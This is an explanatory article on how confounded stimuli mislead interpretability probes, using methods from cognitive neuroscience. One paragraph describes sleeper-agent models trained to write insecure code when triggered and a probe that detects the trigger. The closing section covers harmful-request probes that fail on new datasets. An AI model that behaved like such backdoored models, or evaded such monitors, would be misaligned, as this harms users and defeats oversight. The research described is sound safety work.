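# Controlled Stimuli in Neural Network Interpretability: Methods from Cognitive Neuroscience

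## What a difference in activations can and cannot show

Neural network interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network between its input and its output. Many of its findings are claims such as "this network represents anger" or "this unit responds to faces". Researchers usually reach them by comparing what the network computes on two sets of inputs. Cognitive neuroscientists study brains in much the same way, and over several decades they have learned to choose their inputs, or stimuli, so that a difference in the response has as few explanations as possible.

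Suppose a researcher trains a detector for anger on a language model's activations, and it fires on the sentence "I am furious". Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, points out that the model may have registered anger or the word "furious", and that both explanations fit the result equally well. Other texts can help distinguish them. The detector should fire on a customer's polite remark that this is their fourth request if it detects anger, and on the dictionary entry for "furious" if it detects the word.

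### Activations, probes, directions and features

A network processes an input in layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. At each layer, a language model computes a list of activations, often several thousand long, for each word or piece of a word. Reading the list one number at a time seldom helps because a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many numbers at once, mostly with three tools.

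A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. To build one for anger, a researcher collects texts labelled angry and not angry, records the activations on each, and fits the weights that best separate the two groups.

A direction needs even less machinery. If each list of activations gives the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, the average over the angry texts is one point and the average over the neutral texts is another. The direction is the arrow between them:

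d = mean activations on angry texts − mean activations on neutral texts

The researcher scores a new text by projecting its activations onto d. The resulting number is the activation of the direction on that text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built directions for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in nearly the same way as d. They had the model write short stories about characters who feel each emotion, averaged the activations over that emotion's stories, and subtracted the average across emotions.

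A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels such as "angry" or "neutral", that learns to reconstruct the activations of the network under study as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where h is the vector of activations, the columns of D are the dictionary directions, and z holds the coefficients, nearly all of them zero for any one input. Training penalises both reconstruction error and lack of sparsity in z. Each direction, with its coefficient, is an SAE feature. To name a feature, a researcher or another language model reads the texts on which it is most active and looks for what they share and other texts lack. The name "anger feature" therefore depends on a comparison of two sets of texts, much as an anger probe does.

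A contrast compares activations between two sets of stimuli meant to differ in one concept. The sets may also differ in low-level properties, which are features of the stimulus itself rather than its meaning. For images, these include brightness and the difference between light and dark areas (which vision scientists also call contrast). For text, they are surface properties such as word choice, length and layout. A confound is a property that varies with the concept under study, so that either could explain the result.

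Contrasts easily pick up confounds. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which describes a method for building the two lists of examples automatically, includes style mismatch among its failure modes. If the lists differ in surface form, the direction encodes the difference in format. Sofroniew and colleagues found that properties unrelated to emotion sometimes affected their emotion directions. They removed the main patterns of variation measured on emotionally neutral transcripts, but thought some confounds from the dataset probably remained.

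### A direction that finds keywords

A made-up case shows how good a confounded result can look. Suppose the activation of some direction is 3 whenever a text contains an emotion keyword, and 0 otherwise. Any emotion will do: "furious", "heartbroken" and "overjoyed" all give 3. A researcher who wants an anger direction collects angry texts, 95% of which contain such a keyword, and neutral texts, 5% of which do. The average activations are:

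- angry texts: 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.85
- neutral texts: 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.15

The difference is 2.7 on a scale that runs only from 0 to 3. If the researcher labels every text that scores above 1.5 as angry, she classifies 95% of the angry texts and 95% of the neutral ones correctly, so the accuracy is 95%. The AUROC is the probability that a random angry text scores above a random neutral one, with ties counting half. It is also 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

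Yet the direction carries no information about anger beyond whether a keyword is present. Every text with a keyword scores 3 and every text without one scores 0, whether it is angry or neutral. Collecting more texts of the same kind does not help, because a larger sample only makes the estimate of the 2.7 mean difference more precise. The flaw shows when the kind of text changes. Suppose the researcher moves on to customer complaints, where perhaps 20% of the angry messages contain an emotion keyword and still 5% of the neutral ones do. The mean difference then drops to 0.45, and accuracy falls to 57.5% with equal numbers of angry and neutral messages.

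Two checks would have exposed the problem on the original task. One uses matched stimuli, which differ in the concept under study and are alike in the other properties that matter. "My landlord kept the deposit" and "My landlord returned the deposit" have the same length and topic and no emotion word, and only one of them describes something to be angry about. On texts like these the toy direction scores 0 throughout, so the mean difference is 0 and the accuracy is at chance. (One pair is not enough, because "kept" and "returned" are different words too. The researcher needs many pairs in which different words carry the change.)

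The other check is a surface-only baseline, a classifier that receives only low-level properties. Here it could be a rule that looks for emotion keywords without using the network. This rule would also reach 95%, so the direction does no better than the baseline.

Real probes can come close to the toy case. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces what feeds into probes for several concepts and finds that a small set of lexical features in the early layers largely explains the confidence of a toxicity probe. In the same study, a feature with a high weight for sentiment tracked the register of film reviewing and was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews. Another feature responded to phrases of the form "formal or casual", the syntax of a multiple-choice question. It could be mistaken for a reasoning feature because it appeared consistently in the analyses of reasoning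 and never in those of memorisation.

Comparison with a baseline can also partly support a probe's result. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports probes that use the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to predict which capabilities a user's query calls for. They reached 94% joint accuracy across the labels. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a query but ignores their order, reached 83%, so vocabulary alone was enough for most of that score. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, the bag-of-words classifier fell to 39% and the probes to 60%. The gap between them grew from 11 percentage points to 21, which is good evidence that the activations hold something about the required capability that word counts miss. The probes still lost about a third of their accuracy on these queries, so they probably relied on wording as well.

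A baseline of this kind controls only for the properties it receives as input. A probe that outperforms a word-count baseline may still depend on word order or sentence length.

### Subtraction in brain imaging

The logic of the contrast goes back to the nineteenth century, when the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders compared how long people took to respond in simpler and more complex tasks, and interpreted the extra time as the duration of the extra mental step. *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* (Shulman and Rothman, 2019) traces the standard design of brain imaging back to this method. Researchers record the brain during a task and during a control condition, then subtract one image from the other point by point. They first used this design in the late 1980s with positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer to follow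 blood flow or metabolism, and soon afterwards with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which follows the oxygen level of the blood. They need the subtraction because the effect of a task is hard to see in the raw image. According to Shulman and Rothman, the activity present without any task is roughly ten times as large as the increase that a task adds.

*A review and synthesis of the first 20 years of PET* describes an early landmark, a 1988 experiment by Petersen and colleagues. Participants saw or heard single nouns and either took them in passively, repeated them, or answered with a related verb, such as "eat" for "cake". Repeating a noun and answering with a verb both involve perceiving a word and saying one, so the difference between the brain images from these two tasks should show what finding the verb adds. It will also show anything else that comes with finding a verb,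 such as a longer delay, more effort, or a choice among several acceptable answers.

The difference between two conditions equals the effect of the process under study plus the effect of everything else that differs between them. The subtraction isolates the process only when the second term is zero. It also requires that adding one process leaves the others unchanged, an assumption psychologists call pure insertion. This is why Jones, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2025), in *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on imaging design, devote so much space to the control condition. They advise that in a comparison of faces with houses, the two sets of images should have the same brightness, contrast, colours and variety, so 30 different faces need 30 different houses rather than 5. They consider rest a very poor control, because a participant who lies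 in the scanner with nothing to do may be planning dinner or going over a recent argument. In their view, there is no all-purpose control, so each one has to suit its own experimental condition. A set of "neutral" texts chosen without reference to the angry ones has some of the same weakness.

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network exactly, without the scanner noise or tired participants that make brain imaging hard, and they can run as many stimuli as they like. If the stimuli contain a confound, these advantages make the measured difference more precise but do not remove the confound.

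### Three claims behind "the network represents anger"

"The network represents anger" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence. It can mean that the activations contain information about anger, that this information is about anger rather than something correlated with it, or that the network uses this information to produce its output.

The presence of information is the easiest thing to show. If a probe predicts anger from the activations of texts it was not trained on, those activations contain information about anger in the statistical sense. Even the toy direction meets this standard. However, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorising the identities of words. To catch this, researchers train a second probe on a control task, in which each distinct word has a random label, and subtract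 its accuracy from the first probe's.

Even a clean result of this kind may reveal little about what the network has learned. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated a world with two hidden variables and passed it through small networks. A linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights, once that network was about 100 units wide. It did no better on a trained one. The networks differed when the hidden variables were used to predict the activations instead. The two variables accounted for over 99% of the variation in the activations of a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights, but only about 20% in the random network. The simulation is far simpler than a language model, but it suggests that high probe accuracy is easy to reach.

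For some purposes, it is enough that information is present in the activations. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, and then to do something harmful such as writing insecure code. MacDiarmid and colleagues contrasted the activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" and used the resulting direction as an alarm. It separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it at an AUROC above 0.99. The experimenters attributed this to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions would separate them. This helps anyone who wants an alarm for these particular models, but it also makes the high score weak evidence that the direction stands for danger.

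Controlled stimuli are most useful for supporting the claim that a direction or feature represents a concept itself rather than a correlate. No single experiment proves this, so researchers rule out alternative explanations one at a time. A set of texts without keywords rules out keywords as the explanation, and a set of texts of equal length rules out length. The strength of the claim depends on which alternatives have been ruled out. Someone can always propose another, so it matters how plausible each one was to begin with.

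A difference in activations does not by itself show that the network uses the information. *Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal Imaging Evidence* (Jun and Yoo, 2018) describes how a brain region may become active during a mental process only because it responds to another region that carries out the process. Damage to the first region would then leave the process intact. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see. The paper reports that language models can similarly encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require.

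Researchers test whether a network uses a direction by steering or patching its activations and observing the output. A positive result doesn't show what the direction represents. For instance, a network could use the toy keyword direction to continue an emotional text in emotional language. Raising the activation along that direction would then make the output more emotional, and a researcher who had tried this only on angry texts might take it as proof that the direction represents anger.

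## How neuroscience matches stimuli, and the limits of matching

The surest way to keep stimulus properties from explaining a result is to use the same stimuli in both conditions. Tanaka and Curran (2001) did this by showing the same dog and bird pictures to dog experts and bird experts. Each picture fell within one group's expertise and outside the other's, so the pictures themselves could not explain the effect of expertise on brain activity. *Controlling low-level image properties* (Willenbockel, Sadr and colleagues, 2010) contrasts this experiment with the many studies that cannot use the same stimuli in both conditions. A comparison of faces with houses, for example, requires different images for each category.

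Low-level differences between images may explain a long disagreement over how quickly the brain tells faces from other objects. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp millisecond by millisecond. Some EEG studies found the first face-specific response about 170 milliseconds after the image appeared, while others found one after only 50 to 80 milliseconds. Willenbockel and colleagues point out that these studies controlled their images to different degrees, so the very early "face" responses may partly reflect luminance or detail.

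### Equalising images

Willenbockel and colleagues wrote SHINE, a software toolbox that matches a set of greyscale images on chosen low-level properties. Vision scientists still rely on it. In *The SHINIER the Better*, Salvas-Hébert, Dupuis-Roy and colleagues count more than 1,350 citations of SHINE, which they have adapted for Python.

The simplest option equalises mean luminance and luminance contrast, which here means the standard deviation of the pixel values. For a pixel with value x, in an image with mean m and standard deviation s, the new value is:

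x′ = S × (x − m) / s + M

M is the average of the image means over the whole set, and S is the average of the image standard deviations. After matching, every image has mean M and standard deviation S.

Two images can share both numbers and still differ, for instance if one has a few very bright spots and the other has none. A stricter method matches the whole luminance histogram, the count of pixels at each brightness. SHINE sorts an image's pixels from darkest to lightest and sorts a target list of brightness values the same way, by default the average over the set. It then gives the darkest pixel the darkest target value, the next pixel the next value, and so on, breaking ties at random. The resulting images all contain the same pixel values in different arrangements.

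Spatial frequency is harder to match. Fourier analysis breaks an image into a sum of striped patterns, each with a stripe width, an orientation, a strength (amplitude) and a position (phase). Wide stripes carry blurred shapes and narrow ones carry fine detail. SHINE replaces each image's amplitudes with the average for the set, keeps the image's phases, and adds the stripes back together. The resulting images usually look slightly cloudy, and more so when the set mixes faces with cars. A milder version equalises only the total amplitude at each stripe width, without changing how that amplitude is distributed across orientations.

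Matching the amplitudes disturbs the histograms and vice versa, so SHINE alternates between the two. On two typical pairs of images, most of the improvement came within four rounds. An index of similarity to the originals, which equals 1 for identical images, dropped to between about 0.74 and 0.81.

Equalising images can also introduce a confound. Willenbockel and colleagues give the example of a bright object and a dark object on the same mid-grey background. Equalising each image as a whole makes the background darker behind the bright object than behind the dark one, so the background alone shows which object is present. For this reason, SHINE can treat object and background separately. Researchers also always have to let some properties differ, because images that matched perfectly on every low-level property would be identical.

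### Scrambled images

Scrambling destroys the object in an image but keeps many of the image's low-level properties, so the researcher can measure how much of the response remains. The usual technique treats the image as a sum of striped patterns, keeps their amplitudes and randomises their phases, which turns a photograph into a cloudy texture.

Coggan, Baker and Andrews (2016), in *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties*, used EEG to track responses to intact and scrambled pictures of faces, bottles and houses. They scrambled each picture in two ways. Global scrambling randomised phases over the whole image. Local scrambling divided the image into an 8 × 8 grid and scrambled each square separately, which roughly preserves the object's outline. Participants saw each image for 400 milliseconds. The globally scrambled images came first, then the locally scrambled ones, then the intact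 ones, so that participants didn't know the categories while viewing the scrambled images. The analysis included 19 people.

At each moment, the voltages at 64 electrodes form a pattern. Coggan and colleagues averaged the odd-numbered and even-numbered trials separately and correlated the resulting patterns. If face patterns resemble other face patterns more than they resemble house or bottle patterns, the response carries information about category. The timings, in milliseconds after the image appeared, were roughly as follows:

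| Images | Category patterns appear | Most distinct | Last until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80 | 150 | at least 800 |
| Locally scrambled | 80 | 110 | 400–500 |
| Globally scrambled | 100 | 190 | 300 |

So a brain response can distinguish "faces" from "houses" when the viewer has seen neither. Coggan and colleagues also directly compared the response patterns for intact and scrambled images. They estimated the noise ceiling, the highest correlation possible given the noise in the data, from the correlation between odd and even trials with intact images. Until about 120 milliseconds, the correlation between responses to intact and locally scrambled images was statistically indistinguishable from this ceiling, so low-level properties were enough to explain the early response.

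The later part is harder to interpret. Only the intact images produced distinct patterns long after the picture had gone. Coggan and colleagues attribute this to meaning, but acknowledge that it could instead reflect visual properties such as edges and contours, which scrambling also breaks up. The division is also less clear because when they trained a classifier on intact images and tested it on locally scrambled ones, or the reverse, it beat chance for 40% of the time the image was on screen and 49% of the 400 milliseconds afterwards. And because everyone saw the three kinds of image in the same order, practice or fatigue varied with the scrambling.

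Scrambled images are also not a neutral baseline. Coggan, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *Differences in selectivity to natural images in early visual areas (V1–V3)*, used fMRI and found that the first three stages of visual processing in the cortex all responded more strongly to locally scrambled images than to intact ones. Subtracting the scrambled condition from the intact one therefore gives a negative number in these areas, and a researcher can learn little about objects from it.

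### Texforms

Texforms are synthesised images that keep the local texture and coarse form of an original image, but people cannot tell what the object is. They keep more of the original than phase scrambling does. Long, Yu and Konkle (2018) made them with an algorithm in *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream*.

Long and colleagues studied a well-known map in occipitotemporal cortex, the region towards the back and underside of the brain that supports object recognition. Some large zones there respond more to animals, and others to inanimate objects. Other large zones respond more to things that are big in the real world, such as chairs, or small, such as mugs, even when the pictures are the same size. The map seems to be organised by concept. To test this, they used 120 greyscale pictures with matched luminance, 30 each of big animals,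 small animals, big objects and small objects, together with a texform of each picture.

The texforms produced the same large-scale maps as the recognisable pictures. Measures of curvature and the middle layers of an image-recognition network both predicted the patterns well. Much of what looked like a response to animals therefore does not require the viewer to recognise an animal. But animacy may still play a part. In *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen closely matched objects for shape and still found regions that responded more strongly to animate ones.

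Kramer, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the texforms to study much earlier stages of vision in *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization*. They recorded from a few dozen neurons at a time in three monkeys. Some were in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, whose cells respond to simple features such as edge orientation, and others were in V4, an intermediate area. They then trained linear decoders, the equivalent of probes, to predict animacy and real-world size from the neurons' activity.

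With unaltered pictures, the decoders read animacy and size from both V1 and V4. With texforms, they again read both from V4 and animacy from V1, but they decoded size from V1 above chance in only 7 of 17 recording sessions. Decoders trained on unaltered pictures also worked on texforms of different objects, and vice versa, though less accurately than when they were trained and tested on the same kind of image. So at least part of the signal comes from features that the two kinds of image share. Kramer and colleagues also considered whether V1 and V4 might receive category information later, as feedback from areas that recognise objects. If so, decoding should improve over time, but it was no better later in the response than in the first 100 milliseconds.

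A linear probe for animacy can thus succeed on an area that detects edges. The probe may be picking up a confound, but Kramer and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the brain builds the category from these features. They have some evidence for this, since the patterns of neural activity that best predicted how people judged the animacy of texforms also decoded animacy better than the patterns that predicted judgements of size.

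Those human judgements also show that texforms retain some information about the category, even though people could not name the original objects. When 64 people sorted texforms into animals and objects, they averaged 0.40 on a scale where chance is 0. When they sorted them by size, they averaged 0.17. If animals really are curvier than tools, curvature is evidence of animacy, and a system that uses it to recognise animals is not making a mistake. Texforms show that the responses do not require recognisable objects, but they do not establish whether curvature is a confound of the category or part of how the brain detects it.

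The same stimuli work on artificial networks. Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, trained a 20 × 20 grid of units on activations from the last layer before the output of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, so that neighbouring units responded to similar images. With unaltered pictures, the grid showed large zones for animals and objects and for big and small things. Grids built on an untrained network or on raw pixels did not, so the network's training had produced the organisation. Texforms gave nearly the same zones, with correlations of 0.93 for animacy and 0.85 for size. Someone who had seen only the responses to ordinary photographs could easily have concluded that AlexNet's units represented something more abstract than texture and coarse form.

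The answer can also depend on how the researcher measures the response. In *The representation of shape and texture in category‐selective regions of ventral‐temporal cortex*, Coggan, Watson and colleagues (2022) filtered pictures of faces and houses to change their texture but not their overall shape. In the regions best known for preferring faces and places, the spatial pattern of activity varied with shape but not with texture. But when the researchers measured how much the response declined as images repeated, changing either shape or texture raised it again.

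### Matching lists of words

Studies of language have to choose from existing words, because a researcher cannot change a word's length the way she can filter a photograph. To compare words for animals with words for tools, she lists candidates and looks up their norms, which are published values for properties such as length, frequency in everyday text, and how easily people can picture what each word refers to. She then chooses a set of animal words and a set of tool words with similar values.

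Each further property makes matching harder. Suppose there are 1,000 possible partners for an animal word and one in five is close enough on any given property. If the properties are independent, 200 partners remain after matching on one property, 40 after two, 8 after three and fewer than 2 after four. Psycholinguists kept discovering properties that affect how people process words, and Cutler (1981) argued in *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance* that there were becoming too many to match. In her subtitle, she asked whether anyone would still be able to run a psycholinguistic experiment in 1990. Researchers were still able to, mostly by matching a handful of properties and leaving the rest unmatched.

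To check whether the lists match, many researchers run a significance test on, say, word length, and call the lists matched if the difference is not significant (p > 0.05). Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, looked at 86 articles from the journal *Brain & Language* that reported known properties of their stimuli or participants. Researchers ran such a test in 58 of them, and in 47 of those they took a non-significant result to mean that the groups were equal.

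The result of such a test depends heavily on the number of words. Say the animal words average 5.0 letters and the tool words 6.2, with a standard deviation of 2 in each list. With 20 words per list, p is about 0.065, so the lists pass as matched despite the gap of 1.2 letters. With 200 words per list, a gap of only 0.4 letters gives a p of about 0.046, and the lists fail. Data sets in interpretability research are often much larger, so the test would flag differences too small to matter.

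Sassenhagen and Alday's deeper objection is that a significance test is the wrong way to compare the lists. Such a test uses a random sample to draw a conclusion about a wider population. Here the researcher did not draw the words at random, and she wants to know whether her tool words are longer than her animal words, not whether tool words are longer in general. She can find out by calculating their average lengths. Even a real difference matters only if length affects the response. Sassenhagen and Alday advise researchers to match the lists as well as they reasonably can, report the remaining differences as descriptive statistics, include the suspect properties in the statistical analysis of the response, and collect enough data to support that analysis.

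### Natural stimuli or controlled ones

Matching also changes which stimuli end up in the experiment. Someone who matches men and women on height will recruit tall women and short men. Likewise, if animal words are usually shorter than tool words, lists matched on word length will contain unusually long animal words or unusually short tool words. A result from such lists may not hold for typical animal and tool words.

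Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson (2020), in *Keep it real*, make this objection to much of cognitive neuroscience. They revive an argument by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who complained that psychologists apply a double standard when they sample people to generalise to a population but pick stimuli by hand. Brunswik wanted researchers to sample situations too, and to keep the natural correlations among their properties. Nastase and colleagues add that properties never reach the brain one at a time. Recognising a face means coping with lighting, movement and partial obstruction all at once, and an experiment that holds these constant removes the problem the brain has to solve. Neurons in V1 provide some support for this view, since they respond differently to natural scenes than their responses to simple edges and bars would suggest.

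Their other example is a face-recognition network, which would fail on ordinary photographs if it were trained only on tightly controlled portraits. This is surely right, but it concerns which images a system should learn from, not which images will reveal most about a trained system.

Nastase and colleagues recommend using natural stimuli and separating the variables during analysis. To find out which brain areas handle the sounds of words and which handle their meanings, they would play people ordinary speech instead of lists of words and non-words. They would then compare how well a model of articulation and a model of meaning predict activity in each area. They concede that the variables remain correlated in such data and that rare events provide little statistical power. They would still use controlled experiments to test hypotheses, as long as those hypotheses come from the problems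 that brains face outside the laboratory.

In *In praise of artifice* (2005), Rust and Movshon had argued for nearly the reverse order. They thought visual neuroscientists should develop models using synthetic stimuli, whose properties they choose, and then test those models with natural images. Nakai explains in *Beyond the dichotomy between controlled and naturalistic paradigms* (2026) that a controlled experiment is easy to interpret because the researcher has removed most alternative explanations beforehand. With natural stimuli, the researcher makes assumptions when choosing which features to model. For example, researchers have used recordings of people watching the same film to study emotion, fluid intelligence and belief updating, depending on which features they entered into the analysis.

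Some experiments compromise between controlled and natural stimuli. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* describes studies that alter one thing in a natural story, such as the order of its words, and compare the brain's responses to the altered and original versions. This keeps much of the clarity of a controlled comparison, but a story with its words shuffled is no longer natural.

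In *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex*, Stoinski, Konkle and Hebart (2026) tested whether the map of animacy and size, which earlier experiments had established with small, controlled sets of pictures, also appears with a large set of natural images. They used fMRI recordings from three people who had viewed 8,640 images of 720 kinds of object. The zones for animate and inanimate things reappeared in all three people, but the size map reappeared only partly. Earlier work had found a zone that responded more strongly to small inanimate objects, and no effect of size among animals. In the new data, this zone responded most strongly to small animals, and two other areas responded more strongly to large animals than to small ones.

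The wider range of objects probably doesn't fully explain why the results diverged, because the size differences among animals persisted when Stoinski and colleagues restricted the analysis to the categories in the original studies. They could not find the cause, so the divergence is not clear evidence against controlled stimuli.

### Removing a confound by regression

Anyone who uses natural stimuli, or who could match only some of the properties, has to deal with the others statistically. The standard tool is multiple regression:

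response = b₀ + b₁ × concept + b₂ × nuisance + error

If the nuisance variable is word length, the coefficient b₁ estimates how much the response changes with the concept among stimuli of the same length. Researchers can get the same estimate by regressing out length. They use length to predict both the response and the concept, then relate the residuals, the parts that length didn't predict, to each other. If length has a curved effect and the model assumes a straight line, some of that effect stays in the residuals.

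A less obvious failure occurs when the nuisance variable is poorly measured. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use the example of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In their simulation of 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, which was still highly significant. These ratings had a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of their variation reflected the true temperature. The spurious correlation persisted in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

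A short calculation shows why. Let ρ be the correlation of true temperature with sales, and also with deaths, and suppose nothing else connects the two. Sales and deaths then correlate at ρ². After the researcher controls for a rating with reliability α, the correlation that remains is:

ρ²(1 − α) / (1 − αρ²)

This is 0 only when α is 1, a perfect measurement. With ρ² = 0.49 and α = 0.4 it is 0.37, close to the simulated value. At α = 0.8, which psychologists consider respectable, it is still 0.16. More data make false positives more likely, because the leftover correlation does not shrink while the power to detect it grows. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 30,000 observations, correlations of only 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, a test at the 5% level will give a false positive 25% of the time. At a reliability of 0.4, the figure is 76%. They recommend structural equation models, which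 account for the unreliability of each measure.

In text, some properties are therefore much safer to regress out than others. A program can count the words in a sentence exactly, but there is no exact measure of how emotional or formal the wording is. A count of emotion keywords is only a rough measure of emotional wording, just as a heat rating is only a rough measure of temperature. A direction that predicts anger "after controlling for keywords" may still depend on emotional vocabulary that the keyword list missed.

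Even a perfectly measured nuisance variable is hard to separate from the concept if the two are nearly the same. When they correlate at r, the variance of the estimate of b₁ is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be with no correlation. At r = 0.95 that factor is about 10, so the same precision requires about ten times as many stimuli, and at r = 0.99 about fifty times as many. The estimate then depends on the few stimuli in which one property differs from what the other predicts. For this reason, Sassenhagen and Alday advise matching the stimuli as well as using regression.

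Stoinski and colleagues faced this problem when they tested whether animacy and size are the properties that organise the cortex. They had ratings of 15 properties, including moveability, heaviness and naturalness, many of which are strongly correlated. A common method credits each property with its unique variance, the part of the response that no other property in the model can predict. This is misleading when many properties are correlated, because two almost interchangeable properties will each receive almost no credit even if together they predict the response well. Stoinski and colleagues instead measured how much each property improved the prediction when added to each of the 16,384 possible combinations of the other 14, and averaged the gains. Moveability contributed more than animacy in two areas known for their responses to faces and bodies, and no property dominated throughout.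 The average is a fair way to divide credit for a prediction, but it cannot show which of several correlated properties the neurons respond to. Determining that requires stimuli that separate the properties, such as animate things that stay still and inanimate things that move.

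## Matched texts in studies of emotion and harmfulness

Decoders, the brain researcher's equivalent of probes, can find differences that subtraction misses because they use the pattern of activity across many points and do not need a whole region to become more active. *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* (Todd, Nystrom and Cohen, 2013) showed that decoding, or multivariate pattern analysis, also picks up confounds that subtraction would have cancelled out.

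The problem arises when researchers combine results across participants. Suppose a brain region responds only to how long people take over a task, and twenty people each apply two rules, A and B. Ten of them happen to be slower with A and ten with B. Subtracting activity under B from activity under A gives +1 for the first ten and −1 for the others. The group average is 0, and the researchers correctly conclude that the region does not distinguish the rules. With decoding, they train one classifier per person. Each classifier can use a difference in either direction, so each may reach, say, 70% accuracy. The average is then also 70%, and the region seems to represent the rules.

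Todd and colleagues found this in real data. Several studies had used decoding to locate rules, meaning instructions about which response to give to which stimulus, in the prefrontal cortex. In new fMRI data, Todd and colleagues found the rules there again with decoding, but not with the standard analysis. Once they controlled for differences in reaction time between the rules, they could no longer find them with decoding either. They accept that the decoders predict, and Discover Magazine quotes them as objecting only to conclusions of the form "Brain region A represents information X". Their remedy is linear regression. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, advise fitting that regression separately within each round of training and testing.

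A researcher who studies one network has no participants to average over, but she can make the same mistake by averaging over datasets. Harmful requests may be longer than harmless ones in one dataset and shorter in another. If she trains a separate probe on each, both can score well by using length in opposite ways, and she won't see this in their average accuracy. She can detect it by testing each probe on the other dataset.

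### What control tasks can detect

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label check on probes, called a control task, because a flexible enough classifier can learn almost any labelling.

They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 options. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

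A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its 0.1-point advantage on parts of speech could easily come from memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

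Selectivity also changed which of ELMo's layers appeared to represent parts of speech better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses it to guess the part of speech.

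None of this detects a confound in the stimuli. Take the hypothetical direction that responds to emotion keywords and classifies angry and neutral texts with 95% accuracy. If the researcher gives the same texts random labels, the keywords no longer predict the labels, and accuracy on new texts falls to 50%. Selectivity is then 45 points, well above that of the linear probe on ELMo, but the direction carries no information about anger beyond the keywords. Random labels cannot reveal this because they are unrelated to both the keywords and anger. In their survey, Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they take high selectivity to show that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

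A control task can test for a confound if its labels preserve that confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies activations from a model's written-out reasoning into a run in which the model answers directly, and trains probes to predict which activations will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. This leaves each position's success rate unchanged, so a probe that used only position would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. All 50 probes did better on the real labels, with an average AUROC difference of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone therefore doesn't explain the probes' performance, but this control wasn't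 designed to test for other confounds.

### Harmful requests and their wording

Developers want to detect harmful requests from a model's activations, and probes trained to do this often reach near-perfect accuracy. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated what such probes learn. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap, on last-layer activations at the end of each request, using one harmful dataset and one harmless one. The seven models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

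Accuracy was above 98% throughout on held-out requests from the same two datasets. To test the probes on other datasets, Wang and colleagues trained them on harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and harmful requests from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes then correctly classified between 0% and 31% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark and between 0.4% and 43% of those in the AdvBench benchmark. They correctly classified 79% to 95% of the harmless requests in Dolly, but a probe that labelled nearly every request harmless would also get a high score on that dataset.

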